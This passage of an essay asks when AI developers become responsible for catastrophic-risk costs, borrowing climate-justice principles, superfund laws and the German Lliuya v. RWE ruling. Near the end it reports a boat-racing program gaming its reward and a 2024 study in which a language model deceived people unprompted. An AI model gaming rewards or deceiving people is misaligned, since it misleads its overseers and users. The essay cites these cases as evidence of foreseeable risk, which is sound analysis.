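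Carmen Pavel goes further and argues that before there was a law, no entitlement existed for anyone to be ignorant of. Pollution comes from driving, running factories and producing energy, which people have good reasons to do, so the right amount of it isn't zero. A community has to weigh those reasons against everyone's interest in not being harmed. It could reasonably set the limit at many different levels, and only a legal decision settles which. Pavel doesn't think this is true of every wrong, and neither she nor Bou-Habib would excuse slave owners because slavery was legal.

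Both arguments can be adapted to AI. A developer in 2021 might have known that large models carried some risk without knowing how much testing was enough. Models are also useful, and societies could reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept in return.

### Recklessness and obstruction

One reply is that people who don't know exactly where a limit lies can still be reckless, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. A driver who can't read the speed limit in fog still knows that 90 miles an hour is probably too fast. A country that emitted far more per person than most others had reason to suspect that it was exceeding its share. The IPCC had reported in 1990 that stabilising the concentration of carbon dioxide would require immediate emissions cuts of over 60%. A heavy emitter that then increased its emissions was therefore at fault for ignoring the risk, even if it later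 turned out to have stayed within its share.

How cautious a party has to be depends on how bad it would be to exceed the limit. If exceeding it would be a minor wrong, it may be enough for the party to be probably within it, but if it would be a serious wrong, the party should be nearly certain. The heads of AI companies who compared the risk from AI to nuclear war can't easily claim that the weaker standard applies to them.

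Pavel could answer that nobody can exceed a limit that doesn't exist yet. But if a company could predict that a fair legislature would forbid what it was doing, it would be strange if it could continue with a clear conscience until the day of the vote. If the defence is that nobody could have predicted the vote, it relies on ignorance again, and the charge of recklessness applies as before.

Another reply relies on what John Rawls called the natural duty of justice, which includes helping to set up just institutions when doing so isn't too burdensome. Thieves who blocked a law against theft could hardly use its absence as an excuse. In the same way, a country that blocked a climate treaty because it wanted to keep emitting can't excuse its emissions by pointing to the lack of a treaty.

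A country that cuts emissions first reassures others that they won't be alone in making sacrifices, so continuing to emit can make a treaty less likely. On this argument, a country is liable for its emissions before the treaty if emitting less would have made a treaty more likely, it should have known this, the cuts were affordable, and it did nothing else to make up for not cutting.

For AI, the charge of recklessness is strongest against companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement and then trained larger models, though a company that tested its models carefully and held some back may have done enough about the risk. The companies' records on regulation also differ. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, but OpenAI said it wanted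 federal rules instead. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. A company that helped to defeat the bill has a weaker claim that the lack of a law excuses it, even if it didn't oppose all regulation.

Anyone who relies on recklessness or obstruction to charge companies for work done before the law can no longer simply divide the bill in proportion to past contributions. Two companies that used the same amount of training compute could owe very different sums, depending on how careless or obstructive each had been.

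### Three AI laws

Three laws contain the most obvious candidates for a start date. All of them measure the size of a model by training compute.

| Law | Rules apply from | What it covers | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply |
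| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers must publish a safety report when they release a new or substantially modified model |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar thresholds to California's, after amendments | Much as in California |

The laws' thresholds matter as well as their dates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is enough to trigger the stricter European duties but only a fifth of the Californian threshold.

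None of these laws holds anyone responsible for past work. The European law comes closest, because developers must eventually bring old models up to standard if they are still on the market. But the European Commission has told developers that they need not retrain old models when doing so is impossible.

The laws also do little to reduce the ignorance that Bou-Habib describes. California requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them write it themselves. The European law requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" without specifying how much risk may remain. A developer that reads both laws still doesn't know how dangerous a model it is entitled to build. Bou-Habib could therefore argue that the right kind of law does not yet exist.

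His principle has a stranger consequence, because it makes parties liable only when they break the rules. A country that stayed within its Kyoto target would owe nothing for the emissions the target allowed, and a developer that published its plan and followed it would owe nothing, however large its models were. A law-abiding developer's work would therefore never count, even after the start date.

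### Laws that reach back

Two American states have instead charged companies for conduct that was legal at the time. Vermont's climate superfund law covers greenhouse gas emissions from 1995 to 2024, and New York's covers 2000 to 2024. New York set out to collect $75 billion over 25 years from companies whose fossil fuel extraction or refining, anywhere in the world, accounted for more than a billion tonnes of emissions during the covered period. Each company would pay in proportion to its emissions, "without regard to fault".

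Legislators therefore gave companies no defence of ignorance, but they did take ignorance into account when they chose the period. The legal scholar Rothschild (2026), in *State Climate Superfunds*, explains that they could have gone back much further. Sales records for some companies cover more than a century, and the federal hazardous waste law that inspired these schemes has no time limit. She recommends starting no earlier than 1988, when the United Nations set up the IPCC. Although strict liability doesn't require companies to have known of the danger, she thinks a date when the threat was clear is easier to defend ethically and in court. The sales data are also better for recent decades.

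Vermont starts counting from the year of the IPCC's second report, which found "a discernible human influence on global climate". In the first report, scientists had been less sure how much of the warming people had caused. Vermont's test is stricter than the one behind 1990, because it requires that scientists could say the effect had probably already appeared. Applied to AI, this test would give different dates for different harms, since criminals already use AI for scams and hacking but nobody has yet lost control of a model catastrophically.

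None of the IPCC's main assessment reports came out in 2000, so New York's choice of that year looks more like a margin of safety. Most of the other state bills in a tracker by the law firm Pillsbury also start counting in 1995 or 2000, though a California bill starts in 1990. An Illinois bill that would let people sue over extreme weather goes back to 1965, which is also the year President Johnson's science advisers warned him about carbon dioxide.

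### What fairness requires

The oil companies' main objection to the chosen periods is that charging for past conduct violates the constitutional guarantee of due process. Courts seldom accept this argument, because the government only has to show that it is pursuing a legitimate purpose by rational means. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies compensate miners for black lung disease. According to Rothschild, no court that has considered the question has found that the hazardous waste law violates due process.

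The main exception is *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). Congress had ordered coal companies to pay for retired miners' health care, including a company that had left mining decades earlier. Five of the nine justices excused that company. Four thought the government had unconstitutionally taken its property, and one thought the government had violated due process. A majority rejected each theory, so later courts have found the case hard to use. Before *Eastern Enterprises*, the Supreme Court appears not to have struck down an economic law for being retroactive since 1935.

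Some courts also ask whether the charge is severely out of proportion to what the company contributed, and whether the company could reasonably have expected regulation, given what it knew and how heavily the government already regulated its industry. The second question makes the company's knowledge relevant, even though the scheme supposedly ignores fault.

Rothschild thinks the climate laws pass easily, though she is defending them and no court has ruled on the point. AI developers would have a better argument about expectations, because governments regulated their industry less heavily than they regulated polluters. That argument would not help OpenAI much, since Altman publicly asked governments to regulate AI before he co-founded the company. A firm that trained one large model in 2019 and then left the field would have a more sympathetic case, similar to Eastern's.

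The usual moral objection to retroactive laws is also weaker here. People object to such laws mainly because it is unjust to punish someone for an act that wasn't a crime when they did it, but charging for damage, as Shue argued, need not be a punishment. The remaining objection is that people had no chance to change their behaviour. A legislature could meet it by announcing now that any future charge will count work done from today, even if agreeing on the amount takes years. The announcement would also give developers the notice that Moellendorf thinks strict liability requires, which the Bletchley Declaration did not provide.

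### The rulings against New York

Two federal courts have since ruled against New York's law, for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Twenty-two states and several industry groups challenged it in *West Virginia v. James*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York. On 31 August 2026, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that federal law overrides (preempts) it. She relied on a 2021 appeals court ruling against New York City, which had sued oil companies over climate damage, and found "very little daylight" between that lawsuit and the state's law. She held that the Clean Air Act does not allow one state to impose such charges for emissions elsewhere, and that charging foreign producers would intrude on foreign affairs.

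On 23 September, Judge P. Kevin Castel reached the same result in a separate case brought by the federal government, permanently blocking enforcement on similar grounds, according to *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback* (Jones, 2026).

Neither judge decided whether a state may charge companies for past emissions. Climate Case Chart's *West Virginia v. James* records that the challengers in the first case had argued that the law was unfairly retroactive, but they asked for judgment only on preemption. Pillsbury lists no due process claim in the federal government's case. Sidley's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026) describes the August decision as a strong basis for challenging "retroactive financial liability". That is true in practice for laws like New York's, but the law failed because of where the emissions came from, not when they occurred.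 By the same reasoning, a law that charged only for future emissions around the world would probably have failed too.

The rulings may be overturned, since New York is appealing them (*New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan*, 2026). The challenges to Vermont's law were still pending in early September (Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues, *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act*, 2026). These challenges include a due process claim, so the Vermont court could be the first to rule on retroactivity, unless it also decides the case on preemption.

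The Supreme Court may settle the preemption question first. On 5 October it heard *Suncor v. Boulder County*, in which oil companies argue that federal law bars a Colorado county and city from suing them in state court over climate damage. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broader arguments, while Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome was open. The court also asked whether it had the power to hear the case yet, so it might not decide the preemption question.

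The Clean Air Act defeated New York's law, but Congress has passed no comparable law for AI. A state that wanted to set up a fund like the one Frazier proposed, and count work from 2015 or 2023, would therefore have a better chance now than if Congress passed one of the draft bills that would override state AI laws. It might still have trouble collecting from Chinese developers, because the foreign affairs objection doesn't depend on the Clean Air Act.

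## Sharing costs by benefit or ability to pay, with no start date

A start date is needed only if people pay for what they did. If they paid according to what they had gained, or what they could afford, nobody would have to work out when developers should have known about the danger. Philosophers have proposed both rules for climate change, partly because early emitters did not know they were causing harm.

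Suppose an AI firm founded in 2024 built its first model from research that other companies had published, and hired engineers who had trained at older laboratories. Under the polluter pays principle with a start date of 2023, the firm would owe a share of the costs for every model it has built. Neither the firm nor the companies that did the earlier research would owe anything for that research, even though the firm would have had no model to sell without it.

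### Giving back a gain

Under the beneficiary pays principle, those who gained from a harmful activity should bear its costs, whether or not they caused it. Duus-Otterstrom (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, defends the idea with a story about three cafés. To impress Clare, Andrew spreads a false rumour that Betty's café has rats. Betty's customers move to Clare's café, and Clare only later finds out why. Dave's café does equally well that season because lightning has made one of his trees unusually beautiful. If Betty needs money, it is hard to believe that Clare and Dave should split the cost equally, because Andrew's plan has worked as long as Clare keeps the extra income, even though she did nothing wrong.

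Clare can't plead ignorance here, because nobody is blaming her. A person can owe back a gain without having known where it came from, so ignorance doesn't seem to be an excuse under the principle.

Edward Page (2012), in *Give it up for climate change*, applied the principle to states. In the version he prefers, nobody has to have been at fault, not even the original emitters. According to Heyward (2021), in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?*, a state under Page's scheme would pay until it had either given up everything it gained or put the harm right, unless paying would cause great hardship. So:

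most a party can owe = the smaller of its gain and the harm not yet repaired

Suppose the published research and the already trained engineers saved the 2024 firm $200 million, and the older laboratories' models now cause $1 billion of damage. The firm would owe up to $200 million, although it built none of those models. If the damage were only $50 million, the firm would owe at most $50 million.

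### Rivals in love and business

Kingston doubts that gaining from someone else's loss means you owe them compensation. Suppose Beth marries Adam and breaks Henry's heart, and Ben outcompetes Henriette in business through skill and good sense. Beth and Ben have both gained from something that hurt another person, but neither owes compensation. Kingston thinks the answer would be much the same if Henry and Henriette were naive teenagers who hadn't understood the risk, so it doesn't seem to depend on their having accepted it. Similarly, if an earthquake exposes a vein of gold on someone's land, we don't make them pay for the disaster. The victims in these cases may still need help, but it can come from whoever is best placed to give it.

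Ben and Clare have each done well at a rival's expense, but somebody lied to get Clare her customers. The principle is therefore much more convincing for gains from injustice than for gains from mere harm, and Kingston accepts that people should be willing to give up gains from injustice. But then someone has to show that the early work was unjust, so ignorance matters again. Kingston thinks early emissions were probably no more unjust than the foreman's decision about the grape pickers. Duus-Otterstrom replies that an act may be wrong even if the person who did it is blameless.

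The café story fits AI better than climate in one respect, because researchers publish papers so that others can use them, whereas nobody burned coal in 1900 for the sake of people living in 2026. But publishing a paper differs from spreading a rumour about rats, because if the researchers honestly had no idea of the danger, they had no immoral plan for the 2024 firm to complete.

Page also suggests that early emitters accidentally trespassed on an atmosphere that belongs to everyone. Kingston objects that if everyone who ever lives has an equal right to natural resources, then most of the wealth people have made from land, timber and minerals is illegitimate too, and asking only for the part that came from using the atmosphere is arbitrary. The beneficiary pays principle is similarly hard to limit when applied to AI. If the 2024 firm owes money because it used published research, so does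 every hospital or bank that uses a model based on that research.

### Bills that nobody expected

García-Portela (2022), in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, points out that those who object to charging ignorant people for emissions before 1990 usually accept strict liability when the law announces it in advance, as Moellendorf does. She suggests that they really object to burdens people could not have expected, because such burdens upset plans people had reasonably made.

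If García-Portela is right, switching to the beneficiary pays principle doesn't avoid surprise bills. People in industrialised countries have planned their lives around the wealth and infrastructure that fossil fuels made possible, so a demand to hand over part of it would surprise them too. Without insisting that such a demand is unfair, she argues that anyone who thinks surprise bills are unfair to polluters must think the same about beneficiaries, and that anyone who doesn't object to such bills can't use surprise as a reason to give up the polluter pays principle.

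She offers this as only one interpretation of the ignorance objection, and it leaves out a difference between the two principles. A beneficiary never has to pay more than it gained, while a polluter might have to pay for damage many times larger than its profits. An unexpected bill is therefore likely to be smaller for the beneficiary, though it can still hurt someone who has already spent the money.

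The complaint about surprise is also weaker for AI. García-Portela says how strong it is depends on how long people enjoyed the benefits before learning of the harm. Industrialised countries relied on coal for generations, whereas the 2024 firm opened after the extinction statement and the Bletchley Declaration. Its founders could have guessed that somebody would eventually ask AI companies for money, even if nobody had told them they might have to pay for other companies' old models.

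García-Portela objects that both principles also require proof that the activity caused the harm. Beneficiaries are supposed to pay because the same activity produced both their gain and the harm, so those who gained from fossil fuels don't owe anything for a flood that would have happened anyway. For AI, investigators would have to show that a cyberattack depended on AI before those who benefited from AI owed anything for the damage. Her objection covers compensation and local protection but not the cost of cutting emissions, so by analogy it would not apply to funding for model testing and safety research.

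### Charging whoever can afford it

The ability to pay principle assigns costs to those best able to bear them, regardless of the past. Their share rises with their wealth, as it does in the capacity half of the index that Baer and colleagues proposed.

Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, argues that when the people at fault can't pay, the rich should, even if the problem isn't their fault. He reasons that the cost has to fall on the rich, the poor or the victims, and the rich have the least to complain about because they can pay without giving up anything important. He adds that if the person next to you at a table falls ill, you should help, even though you did nothing to cause it.

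Under this principle, the 2024 firm would owe what it could afford, however it got its money. If it had spent most of its investors' money and had no profits, it might owe nothing, while a rich country with no AI industry could owe a great deal. British taxpayers already pay on roughly this basis when they fund the AI Security Institute.

Most AI damage could instead be charged to the company whose model caused it. Caney uses ability to pay only for costs that can't fairly go to the polluter. *Introducing Climate Ethics* (Blog of the APA, 2021) warns that without a causal link it is unclear why the payers owe anything. It adds that the principle might create perverse incentives if people became better able to pay by doing something worthwhile. Under this principle, a company that grew rich selling AI safety tools would owe more than a careless one that had lost its investors' money.

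Defenders of ability to pay can reply that it can act as a proxy for historical responsibility, as McLaughlin argues in a thesis on sharing climate costs. This is plausible for countries, since most of those that industrialised early are rich. It works less well for AI companies, because much of their money comes from other businesses. Google, for example, was rich from advertising long before it built a large language model.

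Caney gives two reasons not to leave the costs of climate change to future generations, even though the principle might seem to justify this because they will probably be richer. Preventing a problem usually costs less than dealing with it afterwards, and it is wrong to injure people knowingly on the understanding that someone will compensate them later. Both reasons also apply to AI, where leaving the costs to later generations would suit developers who expect their models to make everyone wealthy.

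### Hybrid views

Most philosophers who write about this combine the principles. Under Caney's hybrid view, polluters pay for the harm they caused unless that would push them below a decent standard of living, but those who were excusably ignorant pay only as much as they gained. He imagines someone who treads on a spot on the ground and, with no way of knowing it, harms people on the other side of the world. It would be unfair to make her pay for all the damage, but if treading there also benefited her, she can hardly object to paying up to the value of that benefit.

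Kingston has no firm intuition about this case. He suspects that if we want the treader to pay, it's because we picture her as better off than her victims. If they turned out to be far richer than her, we might reasonably think she owed them nothing special. Heyward also doubts that the benefit is the right limit, though she thinks people who cause harm innocently do owe something. A person who sincerely regretted hurting someone would do what she reasonably could to help, whether or not she had profited. Heyward would therefore limit the payment to what the polluter can afford. Under her rule, if the 2024 firm's first model did harm that nobody could have foreseen, the firm would owe something even if the model had never made any money.

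Caney calls the costs that polluters can't fairly be made to pay "the Remainder". It covers the emissions of earlier generations, any climate change that people did not cause, and the emissions that poor people need to live. He argues that the wealthy should pay for it, and that those whose wealth came about unjustly should pay more. To explain why, he compares two equally rich people, only one of whom came by her money fairly. Both can object that taxing them discourages enterprise and restricts their freedom, but only the one who came by her money fairly can also object that she is entitled to it.

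Caney first applied this to wealth from high emissions, then extended it to wealth from any injustice, since the same reasoning covers fortunes made from slavery. For AI, the extension would bring in disputes unrelated to catastrophic risk. Authors have sued several AI companies for training models on their books without permission, and if they are right, those companies would owe a larger part of the Remainder, though Caney doesn't say how much larger. Heyward asks why people who aren't entitled to their wealth should keep it until the polluters have finished paying.

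The 2024 firm could not claim ignorance, so it would pay in full for the harm its own models did. It would also contribute to the Remainder according to its wealth, though probably not much, since most of the early developers still exist and can pay. Under Caney's scheme, Google would pay for the harm its early models did, up to what it gained from them. If the ability-to-pay principle covered all harm from the era of ignorance, as Kingston suggests it might for climate, rich companies that had never built a model would share the cost of that harm with Google.

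These hybrid views still need a start date. Only a view that relies entirely on benefit or ability to pay can do without one. Caney has to know whether a polluter was excusably ignorant before he can limit what it pays, and Kingston has to know which emissions came from the era of ignorance. But the date matters less under Caney's scheme, because a developer gets a discount for work done before that date instead of a full exemption.

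### The careful, the reckless and the accountants

Without a start date, a careful company and a careless one can owe the same amount. If two companies were equally profitable, but one withheld a model it thought dangerous while the other released a similar model and hoped for the best, they would owe the same under the ability to pay principle. They would owe about the same under beneficiary pays if their profits came from the same source. The polluter pays principle doesn't measure care directly either, but the careless company would usually do more harm and so pay more. A government could add a separate fine for recklessness, but it would then have to establish what each company should have known and when, which is the dispute the first two principles were meant to avoid.

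The beneficiary pays principle also requires measuring the gain, which Duus-Otterstrom admits may be too hard for emissions. To measure how much the 2024 firm gained from older research, one has to compare it with how it would have done without that research, but without it the firm would not exist. Heyward reports that Caney rejected the principle in earlier work for a related reason. People alive today would never have been born without industrialisation, so he denied that it had made them better off. Kingston thinks this problem is easy to avoid, because one can attach the duty to the wealth itself, whoever now holds it.

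The wealth is still hard to trace. The 2024 firm's rivals could read the same papers, so competition probably passed much of the gain on to customers as lower prices. Its engineers knew what their training was worth and presumably asked for higher salaries. If costs were divided strictly by benefit, the engineers and customers would have to pay part of them.

People also disagree about which gains count. *Benefiting from Unjust Acts and Benefiting from Injustice* criticises the usual versions of the principle for counting only gains that derive from unjust acts, when people can benefit from injustice in other ways. Heyward points out that philosophers have mostly overlooked those who gain from climate change itself, as some will if the warming is limited. The equivalent for AI might be a company that sells protection against AI-assisted hacking. The company profits from the danger, but penalising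 it for reducing that danger would be odd.

Ability to pay is easier to measure, since governments already assess wealth and income for tax. But investors can value a young AI company at billions of dollars while it loses money every year, so it would owe a great deal if the scheme used wealth and nothing if it used income. The parties would have to agree on a start date only once, however arbitrary it was, whereas wealth changes every year and they could argue about it each time payment was due.

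## What a developer must have been able to know

Anyone who excuses developers for their early work has to say what those developers could not have known at the time. In *Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, the philosopher Bowman (2015) lists three relevant facts about climate change: it is occurring, greenhouse gas emissions cause it, and it harms people's fundamental interests. On the usual view, which Bowman rejects, an emitter who could reasonably have missed any of the three has an excuse.

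A developer can know that it is imposing a risk of AI catastrophe, although nobody can know the equivalent facts about the catastrophe itself, because none has happened. The developer would have to know that AI could cause a catastrophe, that the chance of this is not negligible, and that its own work adds to that chance.

### How the harm could happen, and who adds to it

Wiener and Omohundro had described how a machine might do harm by pursuing the wrong goal, and by the end of 2016 developers could watch a program pursue one. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program the company had trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, but none for finishing. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and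 went the wrong way, but the program scored about 20% more than human players.

The 2016 evidence came only from a game. In 2024 Olli Järviniemi and Evan Hubinger gave a language model the job of assistant at an imaginary company, and found that it sometimes deceived people without being told to. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites their experiment as a reason to think that fraud by AI systems is now foreseeable. A developer who would accept the danger only after seeing it in a language model could therefore argue that responsibility should count from 2024 instead of 2016.

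It is harder to say when developers could have known that their own work added to the risk. Every tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet a little, but someone training a small AI program in 2012 had no easy way to tell whether it would lead to anything dangerous. For language models this changed in January 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University measured how models improve as they grow. They used a score called loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text, and found that:

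loss is proportional to 1 ÷ (training compute)^0.05

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Some of the measured trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Once these results were published, a company training a larger model could expect it to be more capable, and could expect rivals to read the results and build larger models too.

The curve did not show which abilities would appear or when, so nobody could have used it to predict that a model would one day break into a computer network. But OpenAI had already held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for most of 2019, for fear that people would misuse it. It evidently thought that a model that wrote better text could do more harm.

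### How likely researchers thought a catastrophe was

AI researchers' own estimates are the best evidence of how likely a well-informed person could have thought a catastrophe was. Katja Grace and colleagues asked for these estimates in three surveys, each sent to people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

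| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

The median did not change in seven years, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the second and third surveys. In 2016 the field's professional association told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Yet at least half of the respondents to Grace's survey that year put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% or more. They also read a short version of Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous, and about 70% called this at least a moderately important problem. A developer who claimed in 2017, when the results came out, that experts thought the risk was negligible would have been wrong.

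The figures are rough, however. Most of the people Grace wrote to did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. In 2022 a quarter of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. When Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 296 researchers a slightly different question in 2019, the median answer was 2%.

The wording of the questions also affected the answers more than it should have. In the two later surveys, Grace asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. She asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI. The median was 10%, though it should have been lower because loss of control is only one way this could happen. Many respondents may have meant little more by 5% than "unlikely, but I can't rule it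 out", but even that is more than a negligible risk when the outcome is human extinction.

A more recent survey suggests that many experts have opinions about the risk without having read much about it. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual term for the argument Omohundro made in Memphis. Some of the others may have known the idea without the name. Even so, it is hard to insist that every competent engineer should have known the argument in 2008 if most of the experts surveyed hadn't heard the term 17 years later.

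If developers are excused until they could have known all three facts, the excuse ended for developers of large language models in about 2020, when the scaling results appeared. A company that set out to build general AI has a weaker excuse, because it hoped from the start that its work would bring powerful machines closer.

### What RWE could have known in the 1960s

A German court recently had to determine when a company knew about climate change. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in Peru, feared that a lake swollen by glacial meltwater would flood his house. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for a share of the cost of protecting it. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, he eventually asked for 0.38%, or about €17,000, to match RWE's share of global emissions.

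The two sides disagreed about when RWE could have foreseen such harm. Cornerstone Barristers' *Principle of Corporate Climate Responsibility for Climate Damages Established* reports that Lliuya argued for 1958, citing Charles Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide in the air, and RWE for 1992 at the earliest. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm chose the mid-1960s. By then, the judges wrote, "an optimal observer in the role of the defendant" could have recognised that much higher industrial emissions would warm the planet (translation from Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025)). Some summaries of the ruling mistakenly give Lliuya's date of 1958 as the court's.

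An optimal observer knows more than a reasonable person. The judges said that a company of RWE's size has to keep up with science by following conferences, industry events and the international literature. They did not ask what anyone at RWE had believed or what most energy companies knew.

The chosen date is open to question. Klein and Peters (2025), in *Das Ende der Verantwortungslosigkeit*, quote the judges' explanation for it. One of the warnings cited there, from the German Physical Society, dates from the early 1970s, so it can't show what RWE could have known in 1965. Other courts also need not follow the ruling. Lliuya lost on the facts, so the judges did not have to decide whether RWE could be liable, and Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) describes their remarks on liability as non-binding.

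He lost because the court's expert put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only 1%. His side wanted to multiply this by between two and four to allow for further warming, but the judges said even the higher figure would be too low. They also said the probability a claimant has to show depends on how bad the damage would be. The AI researchers' median of 5% is for an outcome far worse than a flooded house, so it might pass such a test. But their estimate isn't limited to 30 years, and a court would want better evidence than a survey.

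The judges also rejected RWE's argument that its share of emissions was too small to matter. They compared that share with other emitters' shares instead of with the total. No single emitter accounts for more than 3.6%, and RWE's share is about a tenth of the largest. They put the average German's share at 0.0000000628%, so their reasoning would not make individual drivers liable. A frontier AI company would find it even harder than RWE to call its contribution trivial, because it has so few rivals.

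If a court applied the same standard to AI, it would probably choose an early date, because an optimal observer would have read Omohundro in 2008 and seen the CoastRunners results in 2016. A reasonable developer, who reads what most competent colleagues read, might have had an excuse until 2020. A test of expert consensus gives 2023 if the consensus must be public. A test of actual belief would give each company its own date, which for DeepMind is the day it was founded.

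### Leaders, citizens and employees

The Hamm judges asked what a large energy company could have known. At the Center for Global Development, a think tank, Robinson, Mitchell and Tahmasebi (2021), in *Valuing Climate Liabilities*, asked instead about national leaders, because they wanted to send the bill to countries. They wrote a program to search 169 records of the UN General Assembly's proceedings, going back to 1946, for terms such as "greenhouse", "sea level" and "carbon dioxide". The program skipped phrases such as "political climate". For each year they calculated:

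awareness = uses of the three commonest climate terms ÷ all words except fillers such as "the" and "of"

Mitchell and colleagues looked for a lasting rise, since a single spike might only show that leaders had worried briefly. There were spikes in 1961 and 1974, but the trend turned upward between 1977 and 1980. They settled on 1979, the year of the first World Climate Conference. *Valuing Climate Liability*, an earlier version of the paper from the same year, had started the count in 1989, which it gave as the year the IPCC was founded (the correct year is 1988). The team moved the date back because governments must already have been aware of the problem when they set up a panel to study it.

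The method is clever, but it may measure the wrong thing. The search terms also included "environment", "weather" and "ozone", which people use when they are worried about something other than carbon dioxide. The 1974 spike may be partly due to a debate that year about banning the use of weather and climate as weapons. The count also shows what leaders talked about, which isn't always what they understood. For AI it would probably give a late date, since the General Assembly passed its first general resolution on the subject only in March 2024. Applying the same count to AI companies' internal messages would surely give a much earlier date.

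Ordinary people may be excused for longer than their governments. Wündisch (2017), in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Individual Excusable Ignorance after 1990*, argues that individual emitters may be excusably ignorant after 1990, and even well into the future. He thinks this could apply even to highly educated people with almost unlimited access to the research, and he rejects the objection that they could have relied on expert testimony.

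If he is right, the same is probably true of the hundreds of millions of people who use AI models. An office worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter adds a little to the demand for larger models, but could hardly be expected to work out how that affects the chance of a catastrophe. Employees are harder to judge, because a junior engineer who maintains a company's servers may know little more about the risk than the office worker, while the person who decides how large the next model will be has strong reason to find out.

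A company can't excuse its ignorance the way an individual can, because it can pay someone to read the literature. It also can't easily avoid responsibility by keeping the work in a subsidiary. The Hamm judges treated the emissions of RWE's subsidiaries as RWE's own, because RWE controlled their policy and knew that they burned coal. By the same reasoning, Google would be responsible for DeepMind's work starting in 2014, when it bought the company.

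### Companies that did not look

Some oil companies knew much more about the climate than they told the public. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) compared the warming that Exxon's scientists projected between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, and on average they put the warming at 0.2°C per decade. Rothschild adds that some oil industry scientists were among those who realised in the 1980s that much of the warming would come long after the emissions. So they could see that waiting for the damage to appear would mean acting too late.

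Exxon knew this from its own research, which from 1979 included using one of its oil tankers to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea. If a rule counted emissions only from the year a company actually knew of the harm, Exxon would be charged from about then. A rival that had sold just as much oil but spent nothing on climate research would be charged from a later date and owe less.

The Hamm ruling avoids this problem because the court decided only that RWE could have known of the dangers, not that it did. This is easier to prove than actual knowledge, and less damning. Campaigners sometimes blur the difference. For example, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Court Affirms Legal Responsibility of Polluters in Climate Case* links the ruling to the group's own evidence that fossil fuel companies knew of the dangers and spread disinformation.

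Ramakrishnan thinks AI companies already have a reason not to study the risks of their models. A company can use such research to show that it was careful, but the same research can help a victim's lawyers prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew it might. That knowledge can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of toxic chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators often force them to test their products. Regulators have put much less pressure on AI developers, and the public depends on those developers for most of what it knows about the risks.

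Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. A company that must pay for damage however careful it was has less reason to fear evidence of carelessness, but it has just as much reason to fear evidence that its model caused the damage. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing them is riskier but leaves less evidence. If criminals use the published model in a cyberattack, victims may struggle to show which model it was, whereas a company that runs the model on its own computers can keep logs.

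How much looking is reasonable? American courts often use a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Investigating a danger is a precaution too, so one can write:

most a developer need spend on looking = chance that the danger is real × (expected harm that fixing it would prevent − cost of the fix)

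Ramakrishnan imagines a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage, and a $200 million safety programme that cuts the chance of it from 2% to 0.1%. The programme prevents $3.8 billion of expected harm, for a net gain of $3.6 billion. Even a developer that is 99% sure its models could never cause such a catastrophe should be willing to spend up to $36 million on an investigation that would settle the question. A developer that spent nothing on investigating would be culpably ignorant, even if it sincerely believed its models were safe.

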